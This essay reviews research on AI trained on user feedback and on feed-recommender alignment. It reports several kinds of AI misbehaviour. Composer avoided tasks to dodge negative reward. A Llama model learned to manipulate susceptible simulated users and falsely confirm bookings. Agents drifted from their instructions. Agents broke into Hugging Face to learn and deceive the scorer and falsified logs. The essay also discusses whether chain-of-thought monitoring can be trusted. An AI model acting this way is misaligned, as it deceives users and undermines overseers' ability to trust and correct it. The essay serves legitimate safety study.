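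Composer, another Cursor model, carries out whole requests by editing files and running commands. In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) reported that the company could release an improved version as often as every five hours. Each cycle uses billions of word fragments from users' interactions, and staff check the new version against separate evaluations before release. In A/B tests, Composer's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

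Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards. It reads files and runs commands by calling tools. The training software discarded examples with invalid calls, so these calls could never earn a negative reward, and Composer came to make them on tasks where it was likely to fail. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it was not penalised for code it hadn't written. This would have made it edit code much less often, but engineers noticed the behaviour while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

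Both tricks resemble the behaviour Tab's reward was designed to encourage, doing nothing when success is unlikely. Suppose success earns 1, failure earns −1 and doing nothing earns 0. Attempting a task with a 0.3 chance of success then has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so doing nothing is better. Staying silent is useful in Tab, which interrupts people while they type, but someone who asks Composer for an edit expects it to try. Whether avoiding a task is a success or a reward hack therefore depends on what the product's designers wanted.

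Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that training on live users makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will notice it. This is plausible for broken tool calls but less reassuring for faults that users like. The GPT-4o update, for example, did well with the users who tried it before launch. Evaluations separate from the reward matter for the same reason. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a loop in which acceptance of code suggestions both supplies the reward and decides the A/B test, so a model that had learned to win acceptance in some unwanted way would pass the test.

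*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower method used at Tencent. A code-completion model is trained to produce the code that programmers eventually left in the file, after another language model has trimmed it, rather than being rewarded when programmers accept its suggestions. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 per cent over five months, but engineers were improving the method throughout, so the gain does not come only from learning from users. The engineers also had to limit the number of examples in which the right answer was to suggest nothing, because too many made the model too reluctant to make suggestions. Dong and colleagues add that the final code may be a programmer's quick workaround, which the model then learns to imitate.

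### Simulated users who reward manipulation

Unlike bad code, which often fails when run, bad personal advice may please the person who gets it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this risk in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and gave positive and negative ratings. The researchers repeated the cycle of conversation, rating and retraining until the ratings stopped improving.

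Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. When simulated users said they wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and rated encouragement highly, the model learned to encourage them. When a booking tool failed, it learned to tell users the booking had succeeded, since they could not see the error. It also came to agree with even the most extreme political views.

In these experiments every user rewarded the harmful reply, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version of the therapy conversations in which only 2 per cent of users did so. The model learned to recognise those users from what the conversation revealed about them, and it encouraged their harmful plans while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

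A calculation with invented numbers shows why such a small group matters. Suppose 60 per cent of all users give an honest reply a thumbs-up. Suppose also that 90 per cent of susceptible users, but only 10 per cent of the others, give a harmful reply a thumbs-up.

| Policy | Average rate of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.600 |
| Harmful with everyone | 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.116 |
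| Harmful only with susceptible users | 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.606 |

The targeted policy has the highest average, so training favours it if the model can tell the users apart. An A/B test would show a slight improvement. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity can miss the harm too, because they seldom include the cues that trigger it. After training in which 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the real model scored no worse on such tests than before.

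Remedies worked only partly. Mixing in safety examples, even up to 75 per cent of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but made the model look better on the standard tests. Filtering out conversations that another language model classified as harmful stopped the false claims about bookings, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

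Most of this behaviour earned reward without changing the user. Encouraging someone's drug use got a good rating straight away, so any later addiction would be a side effect. The exception was a set of conversations in which users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. The user's action was therefore a means to reward, as polarisation was in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation.

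The experiments show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often real users would reward it. Williams and colleagues got similar results with Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. When they trained on conversations of up to ten exchanges instead of one or two, harm did not increase much. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that longer conversations are safe.

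### Competing for an audience

A model can also learn from an audience that compares its message with a rival's. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people read pairs of messages and chose the one they preferred from each pair. Training made the preferred messages more likely, and in one version the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. The models had instructions to stay truthful.

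The table gives the results of training that included comments. The win rate is the share of contests that the trained model won against the untrained version, so 50 per cent means no improvement. The last two columns give the share of messages that a separate language model judged to contain misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in the other tasks).

| Task and model | Win rate | False or misleading before | False or misleading after |
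|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The largest change was in Qwen's disinformation on social media, which rose by 188.6 per cent, though this was only about three more posts in a hundred. One post gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the source article gave 78. Llama became more truthful on social media while still winning more often, so competition does not always reward falsehood.

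El and Zou's summary pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3 per cent gain increased deceptive marketing by only 5.7 per cent. The summary's election figures also combine results from both models.

The link between deception and success is weaker than the summary suggests. Qwen's sales pitches became more misleading but hardly won any more contests, so at least some of the extra deception did not help it win. Researchers could test how much of it did by repeating the training with an audience that knows the facts and rejects false claims. If false claims increase just as much, winning does not explain the increase. The gain in persuasion carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

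### Goal drift without retraining

A language model can also stray from its instructions during one long task. Researchers call this goal drift. The model's parameters stay the same, but its context changes. The context is the text the model receives as input at each step, including its instructions, new messages and a record of its own earlier actions. Starting a new session with the original instructions removes the drift, whereas a habit acquired in training returns in every session until the company replaces the model. ChatGPT's memory falls in between, because it carries information about a user into later sessions without altering the parameters. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases.

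Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. They instructed a model either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, then used news articles and messages from colleagues to press it towards the other aim. The main score is the share of its budget that the model invested according to its instructions without this pressure, minus the share with it. For shares of 80 per cent and 60 per cent, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

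When the instructions simply stated that the goal was profit, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 across four models. Telling the models to completely ignore emissions significantly reduced drift. The models had more trouble pursuing one aim temporarily and then returning to another. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of the temporary aim, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed very little drift even after 64.

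Arike and colleagues tested whether the instructions lost influence simply because they were further back in the context. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared. Filling the record with meaningless replies from the model itself caused much more drift than the filler did. This suggests that models tend to continue the pattern of their earlier actions, though most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

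Newer models did better in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps of pressure in any tested model except GPT-4o mini. But when other models took over a task from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this across the trading experiments. An agent that behaves well alone may therefore go wrong when it inherits another agent's work.

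Pressure can come from the material an agent works on. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a rule and twelve tasks, with comments in the code arguing against the rule. One rule was to skip a security check to save time. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in all ten runs. The tasks came in random order, so the change was not due to harder tasks coming last. Agents mostly drifted towards security and privacy and resisted pressure in the opposite direction, but comments about usefulness led Grok Code Fast 1 to stop anonymising personal data.

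Long tasks can fail in ways other than drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on such tasks, distinguishes drift from a gradual loss of accuracy. It also describes simulated vending-machine businesses in which capable models usually made a profit but sometimes had a "meltdown" from which they rarely recovered. These meltdowns were not clearly related to how full the context was.

Evaluators still have no standard criterion for separating goal drift from acceptable adaptation, according to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026). GPT-5 mini, for example, disobeyed an explicit rule when it added extra security checks. The code's owner might welcome that if the comments came from a colleague who had found a real weakness. If an attacker had planted the comments, the same response would have let an outsider override the owner's instructions.

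## Whether misaligned feeds are a case of the AI alignment problem

The AI alignment problem is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, especially once those systems are too capable for people to check or stop easily. Several writers have argued that social media feeds already show this problem on a small scale. Their arguments can be combined into one with five premises:

1. Feeds optimise a proxy for what people want.
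2. The proxy departs from what people want.
3. Optimising the proxy harder widens the gap.
4. The people in charge fail to correct it.
5. More capable AI will share this structure.

If all five are true, feeds are early instances of the alignment problem, and their failures are evidence about what more capable systems will do.

The writers emphasise different premises. In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell blames the practice of building machines to pursue a fixed objective that people may have stated badly. He appeals to the third and fifth premises when, after describing how feeds change their users, he asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do. Stray and colleagues claim less. They treat recommenders as one case of aligning an AI system with human values, and look to alignment research for better ways of building them. Vendrov and Nixon argued in *Aligning Recommender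 Systems as Cause Area* (2019) that work on feeds would also help to align future AI, because feeds have billions of users, get quick feedback, and face constant attempts at manipulation.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, gave a broader account in the same year. He argued that machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure over short periods. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but trial and error cannot show Bob whether voting for Alice would help create the society he wants. Christiano expects AI to widen the gap between how well people can pursue easily measured goals and how well they can pursue others, until the easily measured goals determine where society is heading. He expects people to keep repairing the proxies for a while, but eventually the repairs will become too complicated for human reasoning.

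### The gap between engagement and what people want

Few would dispute the first premise, since X has published the weights it puts on predicted reactions. For the second, Stanford University (2026) describes a study of X in which posts that conflicted with users' stated values were more likely to appear in their feeds than posts that matched those values. The researchers attribute this to people engaging more with content they disagree with.

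*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* argues that such gaps arise because quick emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, which makes the reactions easier to predict. The paper does not test this mechanism.

An engineer who worked on Netflix's recommender replied to Vendrov and Nixon, not knowing what it would mean for the system to be "aligned". The engineer said that viewers would prefer its recommendations to random ones, but that they say they want uplifting documentaries and then watch reality crime shows. If following their stated preferences led more of them to cancel, the engineer asked, would that mean they truly wanted to be without Netflix? Because the company earns its money from subscriptions, the engineer thought it fails to give people what they want only if the way they spend their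 own money also fails to get them what they want.

But doing better than random is a low standard, and a subscription shows only that a customer considers the service worth its price. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, users keep coming back as long as they gain anything, even if most of what they view is unwanted. Another commenter, who had been trying to turn off YouTube's recommendations to watch less, proposed a different minimum standard, that users should be better off with the system than without it.

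The second premise can be true even if feeds do little damage. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, examined the sources that Vendrov and Nixon cited for harm to relationships, thinking and politics, and was not convinced that recommenders were a major problem. In 2021 Vendrov and Nixon added a note accepting that this evidence was "quite weak and speculative", but said that their main argument did not depend on it. *Functional Misalignment* still describes the effect of social media on mental health as debated.

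The stakes depend on the size of the gap. Vendrov and Nixon estimate that people spent about 2.4 billion hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million years of human time every year. If better recommendations made that time 1 per cent better, the gain would equal a million years of healthy life annually. The hours come from company figures, but the 1 per cent is a guess.

### Does harder optimisation make things worse?

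The third premise could mean that the proxy and the real value move further apart or that people end up worse off, and the first can happen without the second.

Suppose a post's engagement is its value to the user plus an unrelated error, and that value and error follow the same bell curve. On average, value and error then contribute equally to unusually high engagement. If a feed shows the most engaging of ten posts, that post is typically 1.1 standard deviations above average in value, with an error of the same size. If the feed chooses from a thousand posts, both figures rise to 2.3, so the benefit to the user and the gap between engagement and value both roughly double.

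A few deceptive posts are enough to change this. Suppose the value of ordinary posts is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and engagement matches it exactly. One post in a thousand is bait, with an engagement of 2 and a value of −1. The feed shows whichever post has the highest engagement:

| Posts to choose from | Average engagement | Average value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
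| 100 | 1.09 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | −0.26 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | −1.00 |

A wider search helps the user at first but later harms them, while engagement rises throughout. Real feeds could resemble either example. The second becomes more likely if creators learn what the formula rewards and produce more bait.

Simulation results are also mixed. Planning further ahead made recommendations worse for users in Carroll and colleagues' model and better in Ie and colleagues'. Meta's experiment with chatbots comes closer to a direct test, because putting more weight on predicted hearts brought more hearts but made replies less helpful. The experiments on X and Facebook compared different kinds of feed, so they provide little evidence about what happens when the same kind of feed becomes more effective. A company could test this by giving some users a weaker prediction model with the same scoring formula,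 then asking both groups whether the posts were worth their time.

Some failures need hardly any optimisation. *Functional Misalignment* describes the MusicLab experiment, in which people rated songs by unknown artists. The site ranked songs by earlier downloads, so songs that were popular early became easier to find and therefore more popular. A few songs came to dominate, but they differed between identical copies of the experiment, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its success. The site had no personalisation and no learned model. Some of the faults people attribute to powerful algorithms could therefore come from any list sorted by popularity, in which case they would not show what more powerful optimisation does.

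### Who can correct a feed, and who wants to

Taken literally, the fourth premise is false, because staff can change a feed's weights and the feed cannot resist. YouTube, for example, replaced clicks with watch time, and Facebook set the weight on angry reactions to zero.

The mathematician George Dantzig used an early computer to plan his diet, and the first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next plan included 200 stock cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up. Dantzig could easily spot each mistake before acting on it, whereas a feed shows people its choices before anyone has checked them, and its mistakes are less obvious.

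Stray and colleagues call the usual way of correcting feeds "fundamentally reactive", because companies deal with problems one at a time and often only once they are widespread. Each repair can take months or years of research, labelling and training, and may create a new problem that is harder to measure. Optimising for time spent instead of clicks, for example, may reduce clickbait but make a service more addictive. Designers can only fix what they notice, so problems that affect them and their friends get attention first.

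Some corrections would also cost money. The Knight First Amendment Institute explains that a platform's priorities depend on how it charges advertisers. It may want longer sessions if it charges by the number of people who see an advertisement, or users who interact more if it charges for clicks or purchases. Companies tune their feeds accordingly, so staff who want to reduce a harmful kind of engagement may need permission from managers whose targets depend on it. Zuckerberg's refusal to accept a large loss of "meaningful social interactions" may be an example of this pressure.

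If a company leaves a harmful feed alone because it is profitable, one could object that the feed is doing what the company wants. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish direct alignment problems, in which a system fails to achieve its operator's goals, from social alignment problems, in which it harms other people or society. Social alignment problems usually come from conflicts between individual and collective goals, so they call for rules and institutions more than for better engineering.

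A profitable feed that wastes people's time is directly aligned, meaning it serves its operator's goals, but socially misaligned. This weakens the argument from feeds, because much of the fear about advanced AI concerns systems that even their operators can't control. The objection doesn't cover every case, though, since Facebook apparently gained little from rewarding anger.

Vendrov and Nixon expected companies to correct their feeds eventually. They assumed that if better recommendations were both easy and profitable, somebody would already be selling them. In their view, no company had enough reason to pay for the research, because it is difficult and competitors can copy the results. They expected companies to invest once somebody had shown that such recommendations worked and made money, much as Google invested heavily in image recognition after a breakthrough it had neither made nor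 funded. Meta's use of predicted survey answers on Facebook Reels fits this forecast, since it raised both satisfaction and engagement. The forecast gives less reason to expect corrections that reduce revenue.

In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues described how whole institutions might slip out of human control, a process they called "gradual disempowerment". Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of this work, institutions will need people less and have less reason to respond to them. Any company or country that held back would fall behind its competitors. This could happen without any AI system rebelling, and there might be no particular day on which people lost control.

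On this view, the ability of staff to edit a weight offers little protection, because the danger is that nobody who can edit it will have a reason to. Feeds only partly support this argument. YouTube already lets AI agents rewrite the reward for its ranking model, but people still review the results. Companies also still respond to outside pressure, as Meta did when it agreed to default time limits for teenagers.

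### Outer and inner alignment

Alignment researchers divide the task of building a system that does what its designers want into two parts. Outer alignment means specifying the right objective, and inner alignment means making sure that the trained system pursues that objective rather than another. Stanford HAI describes the outer problem in an article about social media, saying that if we can't write an objective that expresses what we mean, "we are condemned to mean what we say".

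If the designers of the toy feed want items that are worth people's time, version A has an outer failure, because clicks were the wrong objective. A feed trained on users' ratings could have an inner failure instead. If every user during training was settled, it could learn to seek clicks and still get perfect ratings. Rewriting the objective would fix version A but not the second feed, whose objective is already correct. That feed needs training or testing on agitated users.

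The documented problems with feeds, such as clickbait on YouTube and angry posts on Facebook, are mostly outer alignment failures, and both companies responded by changing what they rewarded. The GPT-4o update was probably one too, since users' approval was part of the reward.

A common objection to the argument from feeds is that a ranker may have no goals of its own. The objection matters little for outer alignment, because a clerk who sorted posts by X's formula without caring about the result would produce the same feed. It matters much more for inner alignment, at least under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires the trained system to run a search of its own. Some researchers define inner misalignment more loosely, as any case where a system stays competent in new situations but pursues the wrong thing there. A ranker could fail in this sense without running a search.

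In Krueger and colleagues' experiments, myopic learners came to behave as if they were planning ahead. But in most of these experiments the designers had in effect specified a second objective through their method of selection, and that objective explains the behaviour at least as well as a goal hidden inside the learner does. So although the behaviour may look like evidence of inner failure, most of the experiments don't establish it.

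Inner failures are the main danger in the second half of Christiano's account. Training tries out many policies and keeps those that score well. Some of these policies might seek influence for its own sake, and they would also score well, because a system that does well in training is put to use and so gains influence. They would behave well until misbehaving gained them more. Christiano thinks that an AI would set out to kill everyone only as a result of an inner failure. Nothing in the record of social media feeds suggests that a ranker has sought influence in this way, so feeds are relevant to the first half of his account but hardly at all to the second.

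### How far the comparison reaches

Like feeds, language models retrained on users' ratings have a measurable proxy, repeated updates and tests that reward the same proxy. Whether more capable AI in general will share this structure depends partly on how such systems act.

In the comments on Vendrov and Nixon's essay, one of them argued that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning can carry out complex new sequences of actions in pursuit of an objective. Shah replied that most such systems are better described as repeating what worked before, with possible exceptions among the largest game-playing programs. If he is right, a feed's faults should develop gradually, through behaviour that has already been rewarded. A system that plans could instead adopt a harmful strategy that nobody had seen it use, so experience of correcting feeds would be a poor guide to how much warning people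 will get from it.

Vendrov and Nixon guessed that aligning recommenders would solve between 1 and 10 per cent of the larger problem, though they could imagine figures as low as 0.1 per cent or as high as 90. They also warned that people who came to trust aligned feeds might hand more decisions to AI, even though the methods that worked on feeds might fail on more capable systems. Those methods could also be misused, since a method for reducing anger can also be used to increase it. Shah advised people mainly concerned about advanced AI to work on it directly.

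Feeds are better evidence about how companies behave than about how AI systems do. They show how long staff may take to notice that a proxy has failed, and what managers will refuse to give up to fix it. The makers of more capable AI will face similar choices. But badly chosen ranking weights are weak evidence about whether a trained system will develop aims that nobody gave it.

### Evidence from agents' reasoning

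A ranker's logs can show that it put a post first because the model predicted many replies. The logs contain no reasons beyond the numbers, so an investigator who wants to know whether the feed was using people's anger or merely causing it has to run experiments. AI agents based on language models often also leave a chain of thought, which is text they generate before acting to work through what to do next.

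In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines why. METR, which evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought.

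The break-in alone was consistent with at least two motives. The agents might have wanted stored solutions to their tasks, or they might have wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could pass without solving anything. METR concluded that learning about the scoring was the more important motive. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible as set. Some also wrote about wanting to help other agents.

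The chains of thought also helped to rule out the possibility that the agents had misread the rules, which would have been hard to do from their actions alone. Agents often wrote that what they were doing fell outside their task, and some raised ethical doubts, but these doubts seldom stopped them.

This evidence has serious limits. The transcripts were far too long for people to read in the time available, so other AI agents did most of the analysis, including labelling each agent's apparent motives. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully. Most of the agents labelled as interested in the scoring were also labelled as interested in solutions or in other agents' work. To rank these motives, METR relied partly on a further AI judgement about which came first for each agent, and often found the motives hard to separate.

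The model that did the analysis also powered a small share of the agents investigated. METR found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and could not rule out that the model had been misleading. Some agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions to fool the scoring program, but they did not appear to try to alter their chains of thought. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that one reason may be that OpenAI generally doesn't train on chains of thought.

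Even an accurate reading of a chain of thought may not reveal why an agent acted. Researchers often test this by adding a misleading hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the model's reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) cites a growing body of work in which models omit the true causes of their decisions. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports that the frequency of these omissions varies dramatically with the model and the kind of hint. It also describes evidence that models often settle on an answer early, so much of the later text plays no part in producing it. *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that the task and the structure of the reasoning matter, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

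A chain of thought can still help investigators to detect behaviour when it is a poor account of causes. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) treats these as separate properties and reports two studies of openly available models:

- In the first, models reasoned about security flaws. Measurements of their internal activity showed that they represented relevant information and that it influenced what they did. But a monitor did no better than it would have done by always giving the most common answer, even though it had the correct answers to refer to.
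- In the second, models answered factual questions that came with a hint from a supposed authority. The monitor could tell which answers had changed, but seven different analyses of the models' internals failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change.

It is therefore better to treat what an agent writes about its aims as testimony than as a direct reading of its motives. It deserves more trust when it matches what the agent does, particularly if the action is to the agent's own disadvantage. The agents in the Hugging Face case not only wrote about the scoring but also worked together for days on ways to learn about it and deceive it, and some risked failing their own tasks to gain information for the others. This behaviour makes METR's conclusion more credible than the labels alone would.

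Researchers could test this further by repeating the hacking test in a sealed environment and telling some agents in advance exactly how the scoring worked. If the original agents had broken in mainly for that information, agents that already had it should try to break in less often. If they had broken in mainly for solutions, the information should make less difference. METR could not run such a test on most of the agents involved, because OpenAI had withdrawn the model behind them, even from its own researchers.
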